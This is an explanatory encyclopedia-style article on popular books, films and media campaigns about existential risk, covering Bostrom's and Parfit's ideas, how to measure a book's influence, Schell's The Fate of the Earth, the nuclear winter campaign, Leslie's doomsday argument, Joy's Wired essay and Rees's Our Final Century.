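# Popular books, films and media campaigns about existential risk

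## What is an existential risk, and how could a popular book reduce one?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Since the early 1980s, authors, film-makers and podcast hosts have warned general audiences about such risks, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. Many of them hope that a public which takes the danger seriously will help to reduce it. Many steps separate the sale of a book from any change in the danger, and most of them are hard to observe.

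The term "existential risk" comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a whole country or people, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. Bostrom classed the thinning of the ozone layer as a global, endurable risk, and reserved "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal.

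An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes three forms of catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020), which the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists as extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. Hilary Greaves gives examples of the last two in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation might never return. An oppressive regime could also use new technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people who live after that have bad lives.

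Permanence separates these cases from a global catastrophic risk, which is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom gives the example of a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, which would be "extremely horrible" but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover. The permanence requirement is also difficult to apply. Greaves points out that nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover could be certain that it would last. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom concedes that anyone who posits a permanent collapse needs to explain why the survivors would not rebuild.

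Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the bomb's first test as an existential risk because the people who ran it could not rule out the disaster with what they knew. Probabilities in this literature are therefore mostly judgements about evidence, since there are no past extinctions of humanity to count.

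### Parfit's three outcomes

The moral argument in many of these books goes back to the last pages of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit, who later taught Ord at Oxford, asked his readers to weigh three possible futures against one another:

1. The world stays at peace.
2. Nuclear war breaks out and 99% of people die.
3. Nuclear war breaks out and nobody survives.

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Peace is the best and extinction is the worst, but he asked whether the difference between peace and the 99% war is bigger than the difference between the 99% war and extinction. He guessed that most people would say yes. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that most people do, using a version in which the lesser catastrophe kills 80%.

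If only the number of deaths matters, most people are right, because in a world of eight billion the first step kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills the remaining 80 million. But Parfit thought the second step was very much worse. He reasoned that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so a war that kills everyone also removes nearly all of the history that humans might have had. Bostrom later calculated that if a billion people were alive at any time for a billion years, each living about a century, there would be ten million billion lives.

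Parfit thought two quite different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness, while people who care little about total happiness would mourn the science, art and progress towards a just world that later centuries could have brought.

Others can accept all the dates and still reject the conclusion. Some philosophers hold that creating a happy person does no good in itself, while creating a miserable one does harm. On this view, the empty future is no great loss, and the billions of deaths in the first step may well matter more. Greaves notes that even people who doubt that extinction would be so bad are likely to count a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. The comparison also assumes that the 80 million survivors recover. If they never did, the second outcome would itself be an existential catastrophe, and the gap between it and extinction would be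 far smaller.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and the authors

Ord helped to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. He also founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to relieve suffering. The New York Review of Books, in its review of *The Precipice*, put total pledges at more than $2 billion. Some of the money has gone to charities that hand out malaria nets, where donors can estimate the number of lives saved. Effective altruists compare causes by the good that an extra donation or year of work would do. A cause with enormous stakes can rank highly in that comparison even when the chance of making a difference is small, which is how the movement became interested in existential risk.

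Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time; stronger versions call it the most important one. The argument is that a life in a hundred years matters as much as a life today, and there may be vastly more lives to come. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks* gives two objections: people may owe more to those already alive, and the risks may be so unlikely and so poorly understood that money does more good elsewhere. The argument can also lead to extreme conclusions. On Bostrom's figures, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether anyone should give up the certain rescue of a hundred people for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity's future. But if Ord is right to put the chance of existential catastrophe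 in the next hundred years at one in six, the danger to people alive now is reason enough to worry, even for those who reject longtermism.

Both longtermist bestsellers, *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), came out of this movement. Other writers on the subject have more varied backgrounds. Jonathan Schell, who wrote about nuclear war in 1982, was a journalist at *The New Yorker*. Martin Rees is an astronomer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about artificial intelligence, work at a research institute in California. Steven Pinker, the best known of the optimists who respond to such warnings, is a psychologist.

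An academic who writes a trade book, one that a publisher sells to general readers through ordinary bookshops, probably does so to reach a wider audience. By 2013 Bostrom had made much of the case in journals, which reach researchers. Voters, donors, officials and students choosing a career seldom read *Global Policy*, where his second paper appeared. Money explains less, at least in Ord's case, since he signed over his entire advance and royalties to charities that work on the long-term future.

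Writing for that audience changes the book. The main text of *The Precipice* takes up only about 250 of its 480 pages, and notes, references and appendices fill the rest. The Notre Dame reviewer found a good deal of physics, biology and history in it and comparatively little engagement with other philosophers. Popular books also get less scrutiny, because trade editors, unlike journal editors, usually do not have to send manuscripts to referees.

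### From purchase to policy

A book can help prevent a war or a plague only through its readers, who must buy it, read it and come to believe something new. The belief must also be salient, meaning that they think or talk about the issue often and readily. Someone who believes that engineered pandemics are dangerous but never thinks about them will not change jobs because of that belief. Readers who keep the issue in mind may change careers, give money or vote differently, and enough such choices may lead a government to act.

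Public-health researchers plan campaigns around a similar sequence, called the hierarchy of effects. *A Model of Social Media Effects in Public Health Communication Campaigns* (Kite, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes each step as less likely than the one before, so only a small part of the audience does what the campaigner wanted. The psychologist William McGuire divided the process into twelve steps, from exposure to lasting habit, and The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* compares his model to a chain that breaks at its weakest link.

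The losses at each step compound quickly. If 100,000 people buy a book, half of them read it, a fifth of those readers change their minds, a tenth of that group keep thinking about the subject, and one in twenty of those who do takes action, then 50 people act. These figures are invented, and a small error in any of them would change the result a lot, which is a good reason to want separate evidence for each step.

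| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Purchase | Copies sold over the book's whole life, with bulk orders counted separately |
| Reading | Data from e-books and audiobooks, or survey questions that only a reader could answer |
| Belief | Answers from the same people before and after, beside a similar group who did not read the book |
| Salience | How often people raise the subject unprompted, and where they rank it among other problems |
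| Career, donation or vote | Records of what people did, and some reason to think they would not have done it anyway |
| Policy | Speeches, reports, laws or budgets that use the ideas, and a trail that leads back to the book |

A bestseller rank is weak evidence for the first row and no evidence for the others. *The New York Times* does not disclose how it compiles its list (Michigan Public, 2019), though it prints a dagger beside titles with bulk sales. The encyclopedia entry *The New York Times Best Seller list* notes that the ranking reflects a single week, so a book that never appears on it can outsell one that does.

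A sale also doesn't establish that anybody read the book. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg tried to measure this with the Hawking Index, named after Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*. As he explained on the radio in WDIY's *Tracking The World's Famous Most Unread Books* (2014), the index is based on how far into an e-book its five most popular highlights fall. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* scored 2.6%. But *The Great Gatsby*, a novel of about 170 pages, scored only 28.3%, and The Conversation's *Is Piketty's Capital in the Twenty-First Century really the most unread bestseller* sensibly concluded that the index records where people mark a book, which may be some way from where they stop reading.

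People's beliefs about a risk can also change without the risk becoming more salient to them. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that led Americans to lower the probability of extinction at which they would make preventing it society's top priority, but did not change their preferences between that cause and healthcare or education. A book, which takes hours to read, might have more effect than the single survey question used in the experiment.

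Even a law based on a book's ideas lowers the risk only if the law works, and nobody can count the catastrophes that didn't happen.

Kite and colleagues cite critics of the hierarchy who argue that campaigns also act indirectly, through pressure from the news media or changes in policy. A book could take a shorter route by influencing one minister or rich donor, who could matter more than 50,000 ordinary buyers. It could then succeed even if it failed with the public, and a study of average effects on readers would miss that success. Such influence is hard to check because the evidence rests on a few people's accounts of what influenced them.

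Campaigners with far bigger evaluation budgets than a publisher's often fail to measure the later steps. Of the 93 health campaigns that Kite and colleagues reviewed, 55 collected no data that could show whether they had met their objective. Make Healthy Normal, an Australian campaign against obesity, did measure later steps. In *From awareness to behaviour*, Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) surveyed the same adults three times over a year. They found that, for the most part, people who had reached one step were more likely to have reached the next, from recognising the advertisements to trying to exercise more. Yet a separate evaluation of the campaign found gains in knowledge and no effect on behaviour. The two findings could both be true if people who already meant to exercise took more notice of advertisements about exercise.

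### Self-selection

Surveys of readers have the same problem because of self-selection, which means that people who already agree with a work are more likely to choose it. For example, a town might have 10,000 adults, 1,000 of whom already worry about human extinction. If 200 of the worried adults and 90 of the others buy a book on the subject, and it changes nobody's mind, a survey will still find that 69% of the buyers worry about extinction, compared with 8% of everyone else.

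Polling the buyers twice does not solve this problem if some of them drop out. Suppose 180 of the 200 worried buyers finish the book and answer a second survey, but only 45 of the other 90 do. The share of respondents who are worried rises from 69% to 80%, even though the book has again persuaded no one.

Comparing each person's second answer with their own first answer removes that error, but people may still change their minds for reasons unrelated to the book. *The Precipice* appeared in 2020, as COVID-19 spread around the world, so its readers would have been thinking about pandemics anyway. The cleanest test is to choose at random who reads the work. Schubert and colleagues did this on a small scale with a short text about humanity's long-term future, so they could attribute the difference they found to the text. They also questioned people already devoted to reducing existential risk,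 who sided with Parfit without any prompting. A book's keenest readers probably resemble that group more than they resemble the general public.

### Timeline of the main works

| Year | Work | Author, director or host |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | *The Fate of the Earth* | Jonathan Schell |
| 1983 | *The Day After* (television film) | Nicholas Meyer |
| 2003 | *Our Final Century* | Martin Rees |
| 2004 | *The Day After Tomorrow* (film) | Roland Emmerich |
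| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom |
| 2017 | *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* | Robert Wiblin |
| 2018 | *Enlightenment Now* | Steven Pinker |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell |
| 2020 | *The Precipice* | Toby Ord |
| 2021 | *Don't Look Up* (film) | Adam McKay |
| 2022 | *What We Owe the Future* | William MacAskill |
| 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |

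## What did popular books say about human extinction before 2003?

### Wells and Asimov

Popular writers described the end of humanity long before anybody could cause it. In his 1894 essay *The Extinction of Man*, the novelist H. G. Wells suggested four threats: giant crabs that learn to live on land, octopuses that come up the beaches after bathers, an unstoppable spread of the migratory ants of Central Africa, and a new disease. He argued from fossils that dominant animals had always died out without leaving descendants to succeed them, so humans had no reason to expect better. The crabs and octopuses are hard to take seriously now, and he was probably half joking, but his concern about disease still seems reasonable. He imagined a plague that would kill everyone, where earlier plagues had killed 10 or 30%. All four threats come from nature, although he supposed that European settlers might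 let the ants spread by killing the animals that eat them.

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist who wrote science fiction and popular science, covered a much wider range of disasters in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). He sorted them into five classes by how much they would destroy.

| Class | What becomes impossible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Life anywhere in the universe | The universe runs down or collapses |
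| Second | Life in the solar system | The Sun swells into a red giant |
| Third | Life on Earth | A very large object hits the planet |
| Fourth | Human life, though other species survive | A pandemic or a nuclear war |
| Fifth | Civilisation, though some people survive | Energy and other resources run out |

The most destructive events are mostly the furthest off. The Sun will not die for billions of years, while Asimov thought overpopulation and shortages could wreck civilisation quite soon. He was fairly hopeful about these nearer dangers, which he believed nations could avoid by cooperating.

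Asimov's classes are less helpful to someone deciding what to worry about, because they rank disasters by size and not by likelihood. The fifth class also groups a dark age of three centuries with a collapse that never ends, which Bostrom's later definition separates. He spent little time on why losing all of humanity should be so much worse than losing most of it. Jonathan Schell made that question the centre of a book three years later.

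### Schell on the loss of future generations

*The New Yorker* ran Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* as a series of articles in February 1982, and Knopf published it as a book in April. The first of its three essays describes what a full-scale nuclear war would do. The world then had some 50,000 warheads, with a combined explosive power about 1.6 million times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Schell feared above all that the explosions would thin the ozone layer, letting through enough ultraviolet light to blind animals and kill crops around the world. He concluded that a nuclear war "could lead to the extinction of mankind", though he listed several good reasons for thinking extinction unlikely.

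In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) asked readers to picture two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everybody but does no other harm, so nobody dies early, but no more children are born and the species dies out. Parfit's better-known comparison, published two years later, makes a similar point, but in it extinction also kills the last 1% of people. Schell's sterilisation case removes those deaths, so anyone who finds it terrible must be objecting to something other than people dying early.

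For Schell, that something was the loss of all future generations, which he called a "second death". He borrowed from the philosopher Hannah Arendt the idea of a common world, meaning the institutions, art, science and other works that people inherit and pass on. The common world survives individual deaths, but extinction would end it. He added that the standards people use to judge things, such as usefulness, justice and beauty, all presuppose that people exist, so none of them can measure the loss of humanity.

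Schell went on to argue that nobody has the right to gamble with extinction. The chance may be small, he wrote, but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that people should act as though they knew that a nuclear war would end the species. But if every chance of extinction is infinitely bad, a policy with a 1% chance is as bad as one with a 50% chance, and his readers would have no reason to prefer the safer one. The argument would also count against disarmament, which carries some risk if it tempts one side to cheat.

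Schell argued that governments could destroy their nuclear weapons, the factories and the blueprints, but not the knowledge of physics needed to rebuild them, so any later war might become a nuclear one. He concluded that nations must give up war and with it their sovereignty, which the sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) summarised as a call for world government. In a later book, *The Abolition*, he proposed a more gradual approach. According to a 2020 reassessment in The New Republic, he suggested that states abolish their warheads first and rely on their ability to rebuild them as a deterrent, leaving world government for later.

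The book sold well. Time's *The Fate of the Earth*, a review that ran two weeks before publication, called it a "highbrow blockbuster". Bestseller Archive's *The Fate of the Earth*, an unofficial chart history, has it on the *New York Times* hardcover list for 18 weeks, peaking at number three. The book was well timed, as Ronald Reagan's administration was talking openly about fighting a nuclear war. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* counted some 40 new books on nuclear issues due that year. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books remarked that other writers had been saying the same things for over two decades.

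It is much less clear that Schell changed many minds. Wrong knew several people who said the book had persuaded them to favour immediate nuclear disarmament, but suspected they had "long been inclined to it". That is self-selection again, although Wrong was relying on acquaintances rather than a survey.

Schell had said that future people should exist for their own sakes, because their lives would be good. The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised a moral objection to this in *The End of the Future* (London Review of Books). Suppose humanity could settle a second planet and so double the number of people who will ever live. Staying on one planet would then deny life to about as many people as extinction would. If the missing lives are what makes extinction so bad, leaving the second planet empty is just as bad, and McMahan doubted that Schell would accept this. Some later writers, including Bostrom,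 do accept it and count unsettled planets as an enormous loss. Schell seems to have cared more about humanity continuing than about the number of people, and that view would need a different argument.

McMahan was also unconvinced by Schell's case against nuclear deterrence. Schell had called it a contradiction to avoid self-destruction by threatening it, but McMahan saw nothing incoherent in each superpower threatening the other rather than itself. Schell's better point was that a country has no reason to retaliate once deterrence has failed. McMahan replied that the threat can still work because an attacker has to allow for the chance that the country might retaliate anyway.

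Other critics disputed the physical evidence. Brian Martin, a peace activist at the Australian National University, offered his essay *The fate of extinction arguments* to three magazines without success. Martin (1983) pointed out that Schell had pictured 10,000 megatons falling on the United States, more than the entire Soviet arsenal of about 7,500. The ozone studies also assumed very large bombs, whose fireballs rise high enough to damage the ozone layer, but both superpowers had been switching to smaller ones. In his own worst case, Martin estimated that perhaps 500 million people would die from the attacks and several hundred million more from the breakdown of farming and trade. About four billion would survive, most of them uninjured.

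Martin thought Schell had chosen the gloomiest reading at each step and later dropped the qualifications. He also thought the exaggeration did political harm, because fear can paralyse people, and believing that little time is left encourages them to appeal to leaders instead of building a movement that could last for decades.

### The nuclear winter campaign

Martin did grant that a war might have effects nobody had considered, as Schell had warned. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests would at least halve the sunlight reaching the ground, and might cut it more than a hundredfold. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (known by their initials as TTAPS) worked out how this would affect temperatures. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, land in the Northern Hemisphere cooled to about −23°C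 within three weeks and stayed below freezing for three months. Turco called the result nuclear winter.

TTAPS found that a 100-megaton war would be nearly as bad for the climate as a much larger one, provided that all the bombs fell on cities. Smoke from cities caused most of the cooling, and TTAPS had assumed 1,000 explosions over cities in the small war and about 2,000 in the large one. They had also assumed more fuel to burn in the small war. If they were right, a small part of either arsenal could ruin the climate for everyone, including the country that fired first. Sagan called for cuts to below 1,000 warheads worldwide.

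Sagan was by then the best-known astronomer in America, thanks to his television series *Cosmos*, and he and his colleagues planned the announcement with care:

- In April 1983 almost 100 scientists examined the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the same month the organisers of a planned public conference hired a public-relations firm, Porter Novelli.
- On 30 October, *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, carried an article by Sagan with paintings of the Earth going dark.
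- On 31 October and 1 November the conference met in Washington, with a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. Its leading speakers were Sagan and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who later lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon over the price of metals.
- On 23 December the journal *Science* published the TTAPS paper.

The conference opened on Halloween, and Fellman recalled in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* that Sagan told the audience he wished he had "only a ghost story" for them. The television film *The Day After* aired that November, so Americans saw two new pictures of nuclear war within a month. Peace campaigners were delighted, and the head of the campaign for a nuclear freeze said in Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* that nobody could dismiss the study as activists' rhetoric.

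Estimates of the audience for the *Parade* article differ widely. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that more than 10 million Americans received the issue, while *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a master's thesis on the campaign, gives the magazine 80 million readers. Several people may have read each copy, but neither figure shows how many people read Sagan's article.

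In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) argued that the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence could require, since fewer than 3,000 cities in the world had 100,000 people or more. A box headed "Something you can do" invited readers to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and *Parade* offered to deliver the letters. Powell remarks on the gap between the greatest disaster in history and a pair of letters. He also cites a study of American high-school seniors by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who separated worry about nuclear war from despair about it. Students who worried often were more interested in politics than average, while students who despaired were less interested. The study can't show whether these feelings or the level of political interest came first, but it suggests that a campaigner who frightens people also needs to give them something plausible to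 do.

The loudest complaint was that the publicity came before the paper. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an attack from a libertarian magazine, objected that scientists do not normally pay for and launch a publicity campaign before they publish the research, and likened the arrangement to stock-market manipulation. It put the cost of the publicity at $100,000, a figure from the firm's own chairman. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, could point to the April meeting, and by then the team had sent its paper to *Science*. So other scientists had checked the work before the public heard of it. But for almost eight weeks, while the story was in the news, outsiders could not read the paper and judge its assumptions.

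TTAPS assumed that smoke would cover the whole hemisphere evenly and at once, and left out the heat stored in the oceans. Both choices made the predicted cooling more severe. *Reason* favoured missile defence and had its own political motives, but its criticism was sound on these points. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model with oceans and moving air, and found milder cooling, which some called a nuclear autumn. More recent simulations, some by Toon, have again produced severe cooling, but scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay up.

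The campaign does not seem to have made Americans more likely to expect nuclear war. Powell reports that this expectation had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when Sagan's article appeared.

### Leslie and the doomsday argument

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, published *The End of the World* in 1996, after the Cold War had ended, and nuclear war was one of many dangers he covered. He also discussed engineered diseases, the loss of the ozone layer and runaway greenhouse warming. His list included physics experiments that might destroy the planet, tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything, and computers that replace people. He counted bad philosophy as a threat too, since some philosophers teach that the extinction of all intelligent life would not be a tragedy.

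From this survey Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, which he admitted was a "guesstimate". He then gave humanity perhaps a 70% chance of surviving the five centuries in the book, which implies a 30% risk. *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), a newspaper article from the same year, put the risk at 40%. The increase comes from the doomsday argument rather than any new danger. The cosmologist Brandon Carter devised the argument in the early 1980s, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott later found it independently.

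The argument starts from a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so someone alive today has a rank of about 100 billion. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever be born is either 200 billion, in which case the end is fairly near, or 200 trillion, in which case humanity has a very long future. Suppose also that, judging from the dangers alone, the smaller total has a 1% chance.

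The next step is to treat yourself as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live. If the total is 200 billion, the chance of having any particular rank is 1 in 200 billion. If it is 200 trillion, the chance is 1 in 200 trillion, a thousand times smaller. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, you multiply each starting probability by the chance of the evidence and then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

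| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of your birth rank | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Relative weight | 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 | 99 × 1 = 99 |
| Final probability | 1,000 ÷ 1,099 = 91% | 99 ÷ 1,099 = 9% |

The estimated risk rises from 1% to 91%, and the only new evidence is a person's place in the order of human births. The same reasoning works well with numbered balls. If an urn holds either ten balls or ten thousand, and the first ball drawn is number seven, the urn probably holds ten.

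Many philosophers think this argument is flawed. In *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, published in the London Review of Books, Mark Greenberg called it a "probabilistic illusion". The main objection, which the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks developed in the early 1990s, is that the argument takes account of your birth rank but not of the fact that you exist. A future with a thousand times as many people has a thousand times as many chances for you to be one of them, so your existence multiplies the odds of the larger total by a thousand. Your birth rank divides those odds by a thousand, so the two effects cancel exactly and the risk goes back to 1%.

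Leslie answered that people are not souls waiting for bodies, with a better chance of getting one when there are more bodies. The objection does not depend on souls, but it has an awkward consequence. Someone who accepts it should be almost sure, before looking at any other evidence, that the universe contains a gigantic number of people, because the reasoning always favors theories with more people in them. Bostrom later pressed this point. Neither side has a rule that gives sensible answers in every case, and philosophers still disagree.

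Leslie also addressed the objection that people who do not exist yet cannot be part of any draw. He imagined an experiment in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 others in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, even though the 5,000 would not yet exist if you were among the first three. That seems right, but it depends on the experimenters having fixed the numbers in advance. If the world is indeterministic, meaning that the present does not fix the future, there may be no fact yet about how many humans will live. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) conceded that this weakens the argument and defended a weaker form of it.

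His own estimates take this concession into account. Going from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds of extinction by about eight, and going from 5% to 40% multiplies them by about thirteen. Multiplying the odds by the full thousand would have raised 5% to 98%. The 30% is therefore a guess about the dangers, adjusted by a guess about how far to weaken the argument. Later writers often quoted the number without this background.

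### Joy on technologies that copy themselves

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the large computer company Sun Microsystems, was one of them. He quoted Leslie's 30% in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He traced his worry to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people within decades.

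Joy feared genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He thought them more dangerous than nuclear weapons for two reasons. A bomb needs rare materials and a large industrial programme, whereas a small group might one day make a plague with ordinary equipment and the right knowledge. An engineered germ or a tiny robot might also copy itself, while a bomb explodes only once. If a machine and all its copies each made one copy an hour, there would be more than a trillion of them in under two days. In practice the machines would run short of energy and raw materials, and much of the dispute about self-replication is over how soon that would stop them.

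His answer was relinquishment, meaning that scientists and governments should agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies and should give up some lines of research altogether. This was news because it came from a leading technologist. Karin (2000), a supercomputing director who published a reply that July, noted the "buzz" around the essay and Joy's appearance on CNN. The magazine *Brill's Content* put Joy on its list of influential people for the year. Kilty (2000) was "badly disappointed" by the essay. *Bill Joy's Fears* goes through its premises one by one, starting with a passage about dependence on machines that Joy had taken from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

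John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, gave a more substantial reply in 2000. They accused Joy of tunnel vision because he had predicted the technology's progress without considering the society around it. Their example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until consumers in Europe turned against it. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes nobody will react. It is less reassuring about a germ that a small group makes in secret, since the public cannot resist something it doesn't know about.

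Kurzweil agreed that most of the dangers were real but opposed a broad ban. He argued that only a totalitarian government could enforce one, and that research would continue underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He preferred narrow limits, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and more work on defences. Joy had pointed to the 1972 treaty against biological weapons as evidence that countries can give up a technology. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

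## Why did Martin Rees give civilisation even odds in 2003?

Three years after Joy's essay, Martin Rees wrote a book about a similar fear. Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, an honorary post, had already written several popular books about the universe. *Our Final Century* came out in Britain in May 2003 and in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. It grew out of years of lectures and articles on arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book in the magazine Vision, Rees said he was not an expert in most of the relevant sciences and had tried to quote people who were.

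### Terror and error

Rees worried about both attacks and accidents, which he called terror and error. Biology alarmed him more than any other field. An engineered virus does the same harm whether somebody releases it on purpose or lets it escape. *Worst possible scenarios* (King, 2003), a review for *The Spectator*, highlights the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members went to Africa in the 1990s to look for the Ebola virus. They failed to find it, but Rees thought a later group might be able to make such a virus.

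The book covers many other dangers. Rees thought the nuclear threat had receded since the Cold War but could return. He also discussed climate change, other environmental damage, asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, though he considered the last two too rare to worry much about. Another danger was "grey goo", a nickname for the runaway self-copying machines that Leslie and Joy had feared. Campbell (2003), reviewing the book on his own website, thought the idea sounded like science fiction, but Rees would not rule it out.

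The strangest chapters are about physics experiments that smash atoms together. In theory, such an experiment might create a black hole, or a strangelet, a compressed lump of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of the same. The experiment might even tear space, and the damage would spread outwards at the speed of light. Rees thought all this extremely unlikely. He raised it because a few physicists would be taking the risk on behalf of everyone else, and he wanted to know who should decide whether to allow it.

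His remedies were modest by comparison. He wanted scientists to consider how others might misuse their work, and governments to narrow the gap between rich and poor, which might leave fewer people with a grievance. He also thought people might have to accept far more surveillance. He told Vision he would like money and effort to move towards environmentally friendly technologies, but he admitted that any ban on dangerous research would be very hard to enforce worldwide.

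### A million fingers on the button

Like Joy, Rees contrasted nuclear weapons, which only a handful of leaders control, with biotechnology, which small groups could use. Very few people want to cause mass death, but Rees argued that their number matters much more once each can do enormous harm. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), an article written to launch the book, he imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine".

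Some invented numbers show how the risk adds up. Suppose that a million people have the means to cause a disaster, and that each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any given year, through malice or carelessness. Each person then has a 0.9999999 chance of causing no disaster that year. If they all act independently, the chance that none of them causes one is that number multiplied by itself a million times, or about 90.5%. That leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster every year, and at that rate a disaster becomes more likely than not within seven years.

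The result depends almost entirely on the number of capable people and the chance that each one causes a disaster. With 10,000 capable people, the risk drops to about 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. Nobody has measured the chance that each person causes a disaster, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The assumption that each person's risk is independent also matters. If every company that makes DNA to order screened its customers, the risk from all million people might fall at once, and one famous attack could inspire imitators.

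The illustration also assumes that one person can succeed alone. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes this in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together. Pinker points out that lone geniuses rarely achieve great technical feats, and that complicated plots tend to fail through bad luck, incompetence or betrayal. Rees answers that even one success is too many if the damage spreads worldwide. The article mentions a Canadian team that synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that smallpox could be made too. This shows that the capability is spreading, though so far to trained researchers rather than embittered loners.

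Rees doubted that the world would ever reach a stage where anyone could own a doomsday machine. He expected that, long before that point, millions of people would be able to carry out something like the worst terrorist attacks of the time. Repeated attacks that nobody could prevent might then wear society down without any single attack ending it.

### What the 50:50 figure covers

Rees wrote that he thought the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" would last until the end of the century. When Vision asked whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no. He meant a 50% chance of "a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war", and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. The two statements differ slightly, since a civilisation might survive such a setback.

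Both are far from a 50% chance of extinction. Rees was mostly describing a global catastrophic risk, as defined at the start, and only some such catastrophes would be existential. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a setback of this size has a 50% chance of happening, that one in ten such setbacks is permanent, and that one in fifty kills everybody. The existential risk would then be 5% and the extinction risk 1%.

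Rees's even odds probably reflected uncertainty more than calculation. He told Vision that they showed he was "very open-minded" about whether things would get better or end in catastrophe. He also noted that some experts put the total risk of nuclear war during the Cold War as high as 50%, and that even a small yearly threat mounts up over decades. A risk of 0.7% a year is enough to reach 50% by 2100.

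Many people nevertheless came to believe that he had given humanity a 50% chance of extinction, and the book's covers probably contributed to this. Rees's article, printed two weeks before publication, calls the book *Our Final Century?*, with a question mark. Tickell (2003), reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education* in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, says that the British and American titles both originally ended with a question mark, and that the publishers wanted to "make our hair stand on end". But Campbell heard Rees agree on the radio that he should perhaps have added one, so it isn't clear who left it out.

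The subtitles caused similar confusion. A later listing for *Our Final Century* (Rees, 2004) gives two together, one about whether civilisation will survive the century and the other about whether the human race will. Tickell gives a third, "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival".

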